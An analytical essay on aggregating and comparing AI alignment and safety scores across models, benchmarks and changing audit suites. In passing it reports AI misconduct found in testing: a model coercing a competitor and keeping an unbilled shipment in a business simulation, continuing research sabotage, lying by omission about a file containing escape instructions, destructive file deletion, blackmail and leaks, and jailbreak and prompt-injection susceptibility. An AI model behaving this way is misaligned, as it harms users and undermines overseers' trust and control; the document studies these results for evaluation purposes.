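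This result might matter little in practice, because none of the models started any sabotage unprompted, and a model may seldom find itself in the middle of an attempt it didn't begin. UK AISI replies that a lab using several models could easily hand one model's unfinished work to another. Anthropic called the result disappointing but thought it a fairly narrow weakness, since Mythos Preview had become better at resisting planted text about conventional misuse such as weapons. If a tester scored "resistance to planted text" as one dimension, the model might well improve on it, but if sabotage of research were a separate dimension, it would get worse on that one. Whether one model dominates another therefore depends on how finely the tester divides up behaviour, as well as on the behaviour itself.

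A business simulation produced another exception. Andon Labs, an outside tester, had an earlier version of Mythos Preview run a vending machine business in competition with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Under the instructions, only the most profitable agents would keep operating after a year, and the others would be shut down. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies to dictate its prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that it hadn't been billed for. The instructions practically invited hard bargaining, so the threat is weaker evidence of bad character than the shipment. Still, neither older model did anything similar.

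Both outside tests used versions of Mythos Preview that came before the final one. The sabotage rate fell between the two snapshots, and Anthropic expected the final model to do at least modestly better in the business simulation but hadn't been able to give Andon Labs access to check. So Mythos Preview probably didn't match or beat Opus 4.6 on every measure, but it came close enough that the exceptions decide the ranking only for someone who gives them a lot of weight. A lab that lets AI agents take over one another's research might be justified in weighting the exceptions that heavily.

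### Changing the weights can reverse the order

Most comparisons are less one-sided. Here are three invented models with scores for three faults, where lower is better:

| Model | Misuse | Deception | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

With C set aside for now, B leads A under equal weights, by 1.47 to 1.53 (lower is better). If misuse gets a weight of 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each, A leads by 1.40 to 1.52. Both calculations are correct and the models' behaviour is the same in each, so the ranking reverses only because the weights changed.

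If misuse has weight w and the other two faults share the rest equally, A's score minus B's is 0.3 − 0.7w, so the ranking flips when w is about 0.43. A company offering a chatbot to the public, including people who mean harm, might reasonably give misuse more weight than that and choose A. A company whose own staff use the model to manage servers would worry more about recklessness and choose B. The two companies could disagree about which model is better aligned even if they accept all the same scores.

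### What the other formulas assume

Changing the formula can matter as much as changing the weights. With an arithmetic mean, a good score makes up for a bad one at a fixed rate. A one-point rise in recklessness cancels a one-point drop in sycophancy, whether recklessness rises from 1 to 2 or from 8 to 9. That makes sense only if a point represents about the same amount of harm throughout both scales, and nothing guarantees this for a judge model's 0-to-10 scores.

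A geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes a root, which gives a lower average when the scores are uneven. If one model scores 9 and 1 and another scores 5 and 5, both have an arithmetic mean of 5, but the first has a geometric mean of only 3. This penalises the uneven model when higher scores are better. If the scores measure faults, however, lower is better, so the uneven model ranks ahead for having one serious fault and one very mild one. Anyone using a geometric mean should first reverse such scores so that higher is better.

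A worst-dimension rule compares only the models' worst scores. It ranks B ahead of A because B's worst score is 1.6 and A's is 2.0. This suits cases where one serious fault should disqualify a model, whatever its strengths. But chance often makes the worst of 41 noisy scores worse than it should be, and the rule still makes sense only if a 2 for recklessness is as bad as a 2 for deception.

*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) points out that rankings based on the arithmetic mean can conflict with rankings based on other kinds of mean. It offers eight procedures that use only each model's rank on each criterion. Using ranks avoids the problem of mismatched scales but discards the size of each gap, so a tiny lead counts as much as a huge one.

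Scaling the scores relative to the tested group is another way to make them comparable. On each dimension, the best model gets 1, the worst gets 0 and the others fall in between. With only A and B in the group, B wins by an average of 0.67 to 0.33 because it is better on two of the three dimensions. If C joins, its terrible scores for deception and recklessness widen the range on those dimensions, so A's small deficits against B count for less. A now wins by 0.92 to 0.67. Adding C changes which model comes first, even though C comes last by a wide margin.

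A published composite shows several of these effects at once. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent twelve models 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then wrapped in jailbreak templates, which are texts designed to get a model to drop its guard. For readers who want a single number, Pal combines four measures:

- how often the wrapped requests succeed
- how often the model's reply is too confused to count as either a refusal or compliance
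- how much wrapping raises the success rate
- how much more often cybercrime requests succeed than requests related to weapons of mass destruction

Each of the four measures runs from 0 for the worst of the twelve models to 100 for the best, and the composite is their geometric mean. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 100, even though 9.4% of the wrapped requests succeeded against it. A geometric mean reaches 100 only if all four parts do, so Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best on every measure, and any sensible formula would put it first.

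Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, ranks last with a score of 0, because a zero on any part makes the composite zero. Without Qwen in the group, Llama-3.2-1B would have the worst figures for successful attacks, confused replies and the effect of wrapping, so its score would drop from about 20 to 0 even though its answers stayed the same.

Pal acknowledges that the composite counts attack success twice, because the first and third measures are almost the same (correlation 0.996). This seems to do little harm here. If we recalculate without the third measure, Llama-3.1-70B's lead over Phi-3.5-mini shrinks from about 6 points to 4, but the order stays the same. Pal offers the composite only as a description of each model's profile, and the composite can't support much more than that.

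### Could the dimensions vote?

Treating each dimension as a voter and choosing whichever of two models the majority favors might avoid the need for weights, but this method has problems known from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language model benchmarks.

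One of their examples compares three older models on questions about formal logic:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. These results form a cycle, so no model is best by majority. Gordienko and colleagues looked for such cycles in the 57 subjects of a large knowledge benchmark and found them in 51.

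Averaging each model's ranks removes the circles but brings back the problem with model C. In one subject, adding the weak model Llama-2 to the list moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, which it had previously outranked. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule based on rankings alone can avoid every such problem. Suppose a rule for ranking three or more models must produce a consistent order from any set of rankings, put one model above another when every dimension does, and order any two models without regard to how a third one ranks. The only rules that meet these conditions are those in which a single dimension determines the result.

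Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, but real rankings may have more structure. Gordienko and colleagues describe one helpful pattern, called single-peakedness. Suppose the models are lined up from most cautious to boldest. Models at the cautious end might do best on a test of misuse, those at the bold end on a test of needless refusal, and those in the middle on a test of good judgement. If every test ranks models lower the further they are from its top-ranked model in either direction, majority voting gives a consistent order. The pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that the researchers tried.

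The theorem also applies only to rankings. A rule that uses the sizes of the alignment scores can avoid Arrow's result, but it requires deciding how many points of sycophancy equal a point of recklessness, which means choosing weights again.

### Do safety tests favour the same models?

None of this would matter much if the same models did well on everything. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models through four tests. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide hostile instructions in material that the agent reads. ODCV-Bench presses the agent to meet a performance target and records how often it breaks ethical or legal limits on the way. Here are the failure rates for four of the models, with averages added:

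| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench | Mean of four | Mean without AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Qwen 3.5 Plus has the best average of the models with complete results. If we drop AgentDojo, Opus 4.6 has the best average and Qwen falls behind GPT-5.4. Grok 4.20 scores worst on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but best on AgentDojo.

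Li and colleagues measured overall agreement among the tests with a statistic called Kendall's W, which equals 1 when every test ranks the models identically and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. They got 0.10 (p = 0.94) and concluded that there was no evidence of agreement.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The calculation leaves out Llama 4 Maverick, which couldn't finish AgentHarm. Ten of the other eleven models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that test barely distinguishes between them.

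The AgentDojo results are also odd, because hidden instructions succeeded every time against Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but failed all 50 times against each of them on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues think that highly capable agents follow every instruction they see, including planted ones, and they point out that AgentDojo's rankings were similar across several simulated workplaces. But the rankings would also be similar if the scores had been recorded the wrong way round, and the published table can't rule that out. Recalculating W from the rounded figures gives about 0.19, and reversing only the AgentDojo scores raises it to about 0.56, which would be statistically significant agreement. So the study is good evidence that one test can decide a ranking, but weak evidence that safety tests have nothing in common.

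A much larger study found partial agreement. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the answers of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks, with more than 5,000 questions in all. Item response theory comes from the design of exams for people. Instead of just counting right answers, it estimates how much each question reveals about whoever is answering. In the version they used, the chance of passing a question is

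P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's "ability", b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ability only means a tendency to give the answer the benchmark rewards, which may simply be a refusal. A model one unit above a question's difficulty passes 73% of the time if a is 1 and 95% of the time if a is 3. A model one unit below passes 27% and 5% of the time, respectively. A pass or fail is therefore much better evidence of which model answered when a is 3.

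Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then asked how few underlying traits could account for the pattern. One general "safety" trait explained only 47% of the variation among 134 models. Three traits explained 77%, and the researchers named them strictness about refusing, truthfulness, and handling of context-dependent harm. They are confident that there are at least two traits but less sure about the third.

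HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, were almost duplicates, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. On two other "safety" tests, models that did better on TruthfulQA, which tests truthful answers, tended to do worse on AHB, which tests refusal (a correlation of −0.56). The models ranged from tiny open ones to commercial ones and differ in many ways at once, so this correlation doesn't mean that making a model more truthful makes it less safe.

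A plain average of the eight benchmarks gives extra weight to behaviour that several of them test. Five reward refusing harmful requests and only one is designed to penalise refusing harmless ones, so a developer could raise the average by making a model refuse more requests of both kinds.

The study also tested seven composites to see whether 25 well-chosen questions could reproduce the ranking of models that the full set gives:

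| Composite | Average correlation between its parts | Match with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three refusal benchmarks, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Five harm benchmarks | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight, plain average | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Health-ORSC, OR-Bench-Hard and TruthfulQA | −0.16 | 0.69 |
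| Three refusal benchmarks, plain average | −0.18 | 0.79 |

The first and last rows contain the same three benchmarks. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests increases the score, raises the match from 0.79 to 0.96. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that anyone building a composite should first make sure its parts are compatible and point in the same direction.

This is good advice for measuring a trait, but it can mislead anyone trying to measure quality. The reversed composite measures strictness precisely, and a model that refuses everything would get the top score. The plain average is harder to estimate from a few questions, but models score higher on it when they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is closer to what people want. A negative correlation between two good qualities shows that models rarely combine them. That is a strong reason to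 publish the two scores separately, but not a reason to stop valuing both qualities.

### When a single number helps

Summary scores can still be useful. Someone choosing between two models has to weigh their faults somehow, and will do it less carefully by glancing over 41 bars on a chart than by using a summary score. A developer comparing dozens of snapshots during training also needs a quick signal that something has gone wrong. If several dimensions measure nearly the same thing, averaging them removes some of the noise and loses little information. Gautam and colleagues found that Petri's dimensions fall into a few clusters, so one score per cluster would probably be more useful than a single overall score or 38 separate ones.

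A summary across clusters needs stated weights and a reason for them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ask evaluators to justify their weights and to check whether each new benchmark measures anything the others don't. A developer could publish several sets of weights for different uses, such as a public chatbot and an unsupervised coding agent. Customers could then pick the set closest to their situation or supply their own weights.

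The developer should also check whether the order stays the same under other reasonable weights. For models A and B, B comes out ahead for 64% of all possible weightings and A for 36%. These shares aren't probabilities, because they count weightings that hardly anyone would defend, such as one that ignores deception. But they do show that the ranking is fragile. Mythos Preview would stay ahead of Opus 4.6 under a far wider range of weights, because it improved on nearly everything that Anthropic measured.

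When no single order holds up, evaluators don't have to choose one. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) addresses the same problem for optimisation algorithms and favours rankings that leave some pairs unordered. It quotes an earlier paper's warning that the choice of method for combining results is "crucial and at the same time highly subjective". A partial ranking would suit Anthropic's September comparison of Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5. Each was ahead on some measures, so both could be ranked above Mythos 5 without being ranked against each other.

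## Do scores stay comparable when the test suite changes?

Ranking Mythos 5.1 against Opus 5 makes sense only if their scores come from the same test. Anthropic revises its audit with each generation of models, so scores in different system cards usually come from different tests.

Anthropic pointed out in its May 2025 card for Opus 4 that the absolute scores depend on a "largely-arbitrary choice of auditor instructions". For instance, a model can't report wrongdoing to the authorities unless some scenario contains wrongdoing. But if several models are tested on the same scenarios, the differences between their scores should still be meaningful.

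In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained that it updates the grading criteria for each generation, then tests every model in the comparison with the same investigator, judge and instructions. Readers can therefore compare bars within one chart, but they shouldn't compare bars from different cards, even if the labels match.

The simpler test of plainly harmful requests shows how comparing scores from different versions of a test can mislead. In May 2025, Anthropic ran it in several languages, and Sonnet 4 gave harmless answers 98.99% of the time. In September, Anthropic ran a strengthened version in English only. Sonnet 4 fell to 98.22%, and Opus 4 fell from 98.43% to 97.27%, which means the same Opus 4 model's rate of harmful answers rose by about three quarters. The newer Opus 4.1 scored 98.76% in September. That is slightly below Sonnet 4's score from May, but clearly better than Sonnet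 4's score on the September test.

### How the audit changed in its first year

| Card | Scenarios | Sessions per model | Investigator | Judge | Tools | Dimensions | Older models named in the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 207 | 414 | Several, usually the strongest model without refusal training | Sonnet 3.7 | Simulated | 10 | Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Sep 2025 | About 400 | Over 600 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.1 | Simulated | 18 | Sonnet 4 |
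| Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | About 600 | About 1,800 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Simulated | 24 | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 |
| Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | About 770 | About 2,400 | Opus 4.5 with reduced guardrails | Same as investigator | Simulated, plus a desktop pilot outside the scores | 29 | Opus 4.5 |
| Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | About 1,150 | About 2,300 | Opus 4.6 with reduced guardrails; Mythos Preview | Same as investigator | Simulated, plus real tools on isolated computers | 41 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |

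Each of these audits used a different judge, and the number of scenarios grew more than fivefold. But the one-sentence definition of the headline dimension, "misaligned behaviour", stayed the same from September 2025 to April 2026. The card that Anthropic published on 30 June 2026 also still groups results under the headings "misleading users" and "inappropriate uncooperative behavior", as the Mythos Preview card did, so someone skimming the two cards could easily think that both report the same test.

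A score can fall only because the list of scenarios gets longer. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic averaged each dimension over all scenarios, including unrelated ones. Suppose that 20 of 400 scenarios tempt a model to leak documents, and that it scores 50% on those and zero on the rest. Its average is 2.5%. If the tester adds 750 scenarios on other subjects, the average drops to 0.9%, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

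Percentage improvements aren't comparable from card to card either. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 improved on Sonnet 4 by more than 50% and, two months later, that Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1 by over 60%. These figures can't be chained into a running total, because the percentages depend on where the scale starts. The May 2025 scale ran from 1 to 10, and the September scale ran from 0% to 100%. A fall from 1.7 to 1.4 on the first scale is a drop of 18%. If we convert the scale so that 1 becomes 0% and 10 becomes 100%, the same fall is from 7.8% to 4.4%, a drop of 43%.

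Sometimes a change in the product forces a change in the test. To test "prefill susceptibility" in the Opus 4.5 audit, the investigator wrote the start of a harmful reply in the model's name and let the model finish it. Customers could no longer do this with Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had the investigator insert complete harmful replies earlier in the conversation. Anthropic later described the older technique as more powerful. A better score for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5 could therefore reflect a weaker attack.

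Even scores from Petri, Anthropic's public tool, are not directly comparable between February and April. Both months' comparisons with other companies' models used Petri 2.0, with 362 sessions per model. But Anthropic used Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges in February, and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in April. The investigators also changed.

Anthropic (2026) also runs a *Transparency Hub*, a website where visitors can pick a model and read a short summary of its evaluations. The summaries are convenient for learning about one model, but using them to see which model scored better would again mean comparing results across cards.

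### How the mix of scenarios can reverse a result

Suppose a developer has an old suite in which 80% of scenarios are ordinary chats and 20% are agentic tasks, where the model works with tools over many steps. It then builds a new suite with equal shares of each. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Chat | Agentic tasks | Old suite (80/20) | New suite (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
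| New model | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.56 | 2.10 |

The new model is better by 0.14 on the old suite and worse by 0.10 on the new suite. Neither model's behavior changes, but their ranking reverses once agentic tasks make up more than 37.5% of the suite. The old suite is the better guide for a company that mostly runs a chatbot, and the new suite is better for a company that uses its models for agentic tasks.

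Suppose the developer publishes the new model's score of 2.10, and a journalist compares it with the 1.70 in the old card. The new score is worse by 0.40, but the old model would have scored 2.00 on the new suite, so 0.30 of the difference comes from the suite and only 0.10 from the model. The journalist couldn't work this out from the two published scores.

Claude models have behaved worse with some kinds of tools than in chat. In a small pilot for the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic gave the model a sealed-off desktop computer with a word processor and a spreadsheet program. Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. In one session, the investigator got Opus 4.6 to put detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Opus 4.5 gave similar results in the same pilot, so the weakness probably wasn't new.

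Anthropic left the pilot out of the main scores in February, but desktop sessions were part of the audit by April. Such a change could raise every model's average score for misaligned behaviour even if none behaved worse. Anthropic also reported misaligned behaviour separately for desktop and coding sessions, so readers can calculate an average for any mix of the two, as long as the scenarios within each group stay the same.

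### What changed for Mythos Preview

The April audit made three large changes at once. The first was the use of real tools. In earlier audits, the investigator made up whatever the tools returned, and it sometimes made mistakes. While testing an early snapshot of Opus 4.5, the investigator formatted a simulated file incorrectly, so the model saw two versions of it, one with harmless advice and one with instructions for escaping containment and avoiding retraining. The model told the user only about the harmless version. Anthropic acknowledged that this was lying by omission, but the formatting error makes it harder to say what the model would have done with a normal file.

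In the new sessions on isolated computers, Anthropic used either a simple Linux desktop or Claude Code, the company's coding agent, sometimes with copies of its own code. Files on these computers have actual contents, so this kind of mistake is less likely. The model can also do damage in ways the investigator might not have thought of.

The second change was the use of Mythos Preview as an investigator, which would probably give most models worse scores than a weaker investigator would. Anthropic replied that the choice of investigator didn't change the overall trends. That supports the finding that Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6, but it doesn't make April's scores comparable with February's, because every score can change while the models' ranking stays the same.

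The third change, continuing real work sessions that had gone wrong, creates a subtler problem because it biases the comparison against the model that produced those sessions. Suppose an old model and a new one each go through the same 10,000 coding sessions. Each deletes files recklessly in 100 of them, but only 20 of those are the same for both. A tester who replays the old model's 100 bad sessions will see the new model fail in 20 and conclude that it is five times safer, even though the two are equally reckless. Replaying the new model's bad sessions would make the old model look five times safer.

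Anthropic acknowledged this bias. Because none of the sessions came from Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic expected any bias to slightly favour that model, mainly in scores for reckless tool use. If so, the bias made Mythos Preview's lead over Sonnet 4.6 look smaller than it was.

The gap between two models' scores can depend on where the test sessions come from. In a separate experiment, Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which Opus 4.6 or some version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. It cut each session off just before the destructive action, had both models take the next step, and used a judge model to decide whether that step was destructive. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets of sessions, but the size of its lead was "very sensitive" to which model the sessions came from.

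The selection favoured Mythos Preview on sessions taken from Opus 4.6, so its win there proves little. Its win on sessions from its own family is better evidence, because that selection favoured Opus 4.6. This test is still imperfect, since the family included earlier versions, and later training may have fixed some of the faults that got those sessions into the collection. Mythos Preview was probably less destructive in situations like these, but it wouldn't be fair to say "half as destructive" or give any other single figure.

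Both models took a destructive step less than half the time, even though every session had originally led to one. Some of the original failures were partly bad luck. If a tester replayed a model's failed sessions and compared the results with the first run, the model would seem to have improved even without retraining. To compare a new model with an old one, the tester has to replay both, using failures from more than one source.

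Other tests have a similar bias. To measure sycophancy in Opus 4.5, Anthropic used 260 points in real conversations where earlier Claude models had behaved sycophantically. It noted that better results might mean less sycophancy in those situations rather than overall. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether models make up missing files or tool results, using prompts chosen because they tended to make Opus 4.6 do this. It warned that this selection raised Opus 4.6's rate of fabrication. Comparing Mythos Preview with models whose behavior wasn't used to choose the prompts is probably fairer.

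### Linking old scores to new ones

Running the old models on the new suite is the most direct solution, and Anthropic already does this. It takes about 2,300 more sessions per model, but everything except the model stays the same. It also avoids relying on old published figures, which may be wrong. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic corrected the results of a coding test in the Opus 4 card.

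The old model must still be available, though. Once developers withdraw a model, outsiders can't test it unless its weights are public. A comparison may then have to use a third model. If model B beat the retired model A on the old suite, and model C beat B on the new one, we can add the two gaps to estimate C's lead over A. With a margin of error of 0.12 on each gap, as in our earlier example, the margin on the sum is about 0.17. For a sum of four such gaps, it is 0.24.

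Chaining also requires the gap between two models to be the same on both suites. In the 80/20 example, the gap went from 0.14 in the new model's favour to 0.10 against it. When the mix of scenarios changes that much, measuring the scores more precisely won't make the chained comparison valid.

Testers can link suites more carefully by keeping some scenarios, called anchor scenarios, unchanged from one suite to the next. Exam boards similarly repeat some questions to make this year's exam comparable with last year's, and call the procedure equating.

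In an alignment audit, for example, the tester could set aside 300 anchors and run an old model on them twice, first with the old investigator and judge and then with the new ones. Suppose the model's average score rises from 1.6 to 1.9. The model and scenarios are the same, so the rise must come from the new investigator and judge, or from chance. If the new judge scores everything 0.3 more harshly, subtracting 0.3 from its scores puts them back on the old scale.

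But a new judge might also spread its scores out more. In that case the usual formula is

score on old scale = m₁ + (s₁ ÷ s₂) × (new score − m₂)

where m₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation of the anchor scores under the old judge, and m₂ and s₂ are the same figures under the new judge. If the standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 2.0 along with the average, a new score of 2.3 becomes 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 1.9. Subtracting 0.3 would have given 2.0.

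If the differences between each anchor's two scores have a standard deviation of 2.0, using 300 anchors leaves a margin of error of about 0.23 on the adjustment. That is too large to determine which of two models 0.1 apart ranks higher, even before counting the uncertainty in the models' own scores.

Equating can correct for a harsher judge but not for a change in what the suite covers. Suppose we treated the new suite in the 80/20 example as simply harsher. The old model's score rose from 1.70 to 2.00, so we would subtract 0.30 from the new model's 2.10 and estimate that it would score 1.80 on the old suite. It actually scores 1.56 there, so equating would make the new model look worse than the old one when it is better. This is why exam boards try to make each version of a paper cover the same material in the same proportions, and why anchors should include every important kind of scenario.

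Anchors also stop being useful for comparing models once every model handles them almost perfectly. Testers call such scenarios saturated. Anthropic said in September 2025 that its single-turn tests were becoming saturated. Sonnet 4.5 gave harmless answers to 99.29% of harmful requests and refused only 0.02% of harmless ones. The company still found the tests useful for catching new faults, but scores this close to perfect leave little room to show that one good model is better than another.

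When a test is saturated, developers can make it harder, but the new scores are then not directly comparable with the old ones. Anthropic did this to a test of whether models play along with questions about invented theories and research, and warned that the results were "not directly comparable to prior figures". For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic tested obscure facts only in the language of the original source. For the Mythos Preview card, it used the same dataset but added translations into 11 other languages. This made the test harder, so a model could score lower on it without knowing any less.

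Leaked anchors can make a new model seem to have improved more than it has, whereas saturated anchors hide improvement. A model that saw an anchor scenario in training may know what to do in that scenario and nowhere else. The longer a scenario stays in use, the more chances it has to leak. One way to check for a leak is to compare the models on fresh scenarios of the same kind. If the new model's lead is much larger on the anchors, that suggests a leak.

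Developers could also publish results from the old and new suites side by side. In the 80/20 example, readers would see from the four numbers that the order depends on the suite. Running both suites costs about twice as much as running one, and the comparison stops being informative when the old suite is saturated. But it can show roughly what a single change did. When Anthropic added a filter that rejected unrealistic messages from the investigator, it reported that misaligned behaviour rose by about 5% and signs of evaluation awareness fell by about 25%. The April audit for Mythos Preview changed tools, investigators and scenarios together, so readers can't tell how much each change contributed.

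Publishing two results leaves the developer free to put the better one in the headline. The developer could avoid this by writing down, before seeing any scores, the version of the suite, the older models to retest, the main dimension and the smallest gap that would count as an improvement. Such a plan would also have settled whether the comparison with Opus 5 should include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's summary left out.

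The plan should still leave room for new tests. Reckless actions became Anthropic's main new worry about Mythos Preview during its development, and Anthropic built two new tests to measure them. Leaving those tests out because they weren't planned would have been a mistake. The developer can report such tests as additions, keep them out of the headline comparison, and include them in the plan for the next model.

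### Same suite, different version or setting

Comparing two models' scores on the same test can still be unfair. One common reason is that outside testers and slower experiments often use a snapshot from before training has finished. The Petri chart in the Mythos Preview card used a "significantly earlier" version of the model, which Anthropic said was generally weaker on the behaviours tested, so the chart probably understates how well the final model would have done. For Sonnet 4.5, however, Anthropic found no significant differences between the snapshots it gave to outside testers and the released model.

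Evaluators have to check each time whether a snapshot is close enough to the final model. In one test of destructive actions, Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview and the final one on the same chart, which lets readers see how much changed late in training and judge how far to trust the results that exist only for the early version.

Settings can matter more than the choice of model. Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 can either answer immediately or reason at length first, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. In the May 2025 test of harmful requests, Anthropic reported each separately:

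| Model | Standard | Extended thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 97.92% | 98.94% | 98.43% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 98.27% | 99.65% | 98.96% |

Sonnet 3.7 gives fewer harmful answers than Opus 4 in both modes. But extended thinking cuts Opus 4's rate from 2.08% to 1.06%, which is lower than Sonnet 3.7's rate in standard mode. The overall figure weights the two modes equally, so it fits a customer who uses each half the time, and probably few do. Anthropic likewise found that Opus 4.6 complied with harmful requests more often when extended thinking was off or the effort setting was low. A score obtained at high effort may make the model look safer than it is for a customer who chooses low effort to save money.

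The system prompt can change the result as well. Anthropic ran its coding tests of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with and without instructions to stop and ask when anything was unclear and to get approval before doing anything irreversible. All three models did better with the instructions. If a developer tested its new model with a prompt like that and its old one without, some of the improvement would come from the prompt, and customers who write their own prompts might not get that part.

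## What besides better alignment could improve a score?

Suppose a developer tests the final versions of an old and a new model on the same test suite, with the same settings and prompts, and the new model clearly does better. The new model may be better aligned, but it may also just understand the scenarios better, its training may happen to suit the audit, or it may have recognized that it was being audited.

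More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and none requires cheating. They lead to different expectations about how the model will behave outside the test, so it is worth trying to tell them apart.

### Greater capability

A weak model might delete the accounts team's folder, as the shipping assistant did, because it had lost track of the note by the time the manager mentioned the ten minutes. A stronger model that remembered the note and left the folder alone would get a better score for reckless tool use, even if neither model cared about other people's files.

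Greater capability can also make a score worse. Fraud takes some skill, and a model that attempts it and fails may look harmless to the judge.

Ren and colleagues named the problem in *Safetywashing* (2024), which showed that apparent progress on safety can be entangled with general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues looked for the same entanglement in benchmarks for AI agents. They tested up to 22 models, released in 2024 or 2025 by nine developers, on four benchmarks. Three of these (InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo) were also in Li and colleagues' comparison. In the fourth, R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and judges whether each record is unsafe.

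Usable results cover 21 models on R-Judge, 22 on InjecAgent and 19 on AgentHarm, with 18 models common to all three. AgentDojo has results for only 5 models, which is too few to conclude much from.

Wang and colleagues measured capability with 500 questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. They standardised each model's two scores and averaged them. Then they compared rankings using a correlation that is +1 when two rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

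The correlation between R-Judge scores and capability depended on the scoring method. Accuracy, with safe and unsafe records weighted equally, correlated at +0.71 with MMLU and +0.49 with GPQA. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only +0.16 and +0.07. Accuracy also depends on spotting danger, which probably takes more knowledge than clearing harmless records.

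Wang and colleagues next asked whether the safety scores predict anything that capability doesn't. They used three outside tests:

- success on 40 retail tasks, each taking many turns
- avoiding blackmail and leaks over 100 decisions in fictional scenarios
- refusing 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three jailbreak templates

To remove the effect of capability, they predicted each model's rank on the benchmark and on the outside test from its capability rank, then correlated whatever the predictions had missed. The first row here shows capability itself, and the others show the safety scores after this adjustment:

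| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (MMLU and GPQA) | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, harmless records cleared | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Greater capability didn't improve every safety result. More capable models did better on the retail tasks but were more inclined to blackmail or leak. When Wang and colleagues extended the two safety tests to about 40 models, including newer ones, the correlations with capability moved to −0.16 for blackmail and leaks and +0.34 for jailbreaks. Both shifts are within the margin of error, so it is unclear whether newer models differ.

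Only one adjusted result stands out. AgentHarm predicts resistance to jailbreaks at +0.72, with a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97 when resampling by developer. Some agreement is expected because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, though the result does suggest that they measure something other than book knowledge. But two models never got a valid AgentHarm score, and if both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would include zero, running from −0.22 to +0.90.

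The small correlations elsewhere in the table don't rule out real relationships. For example, the interval for AgentHarm and task success runs from −0.79 to +0.23. With this many models, the study had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4.

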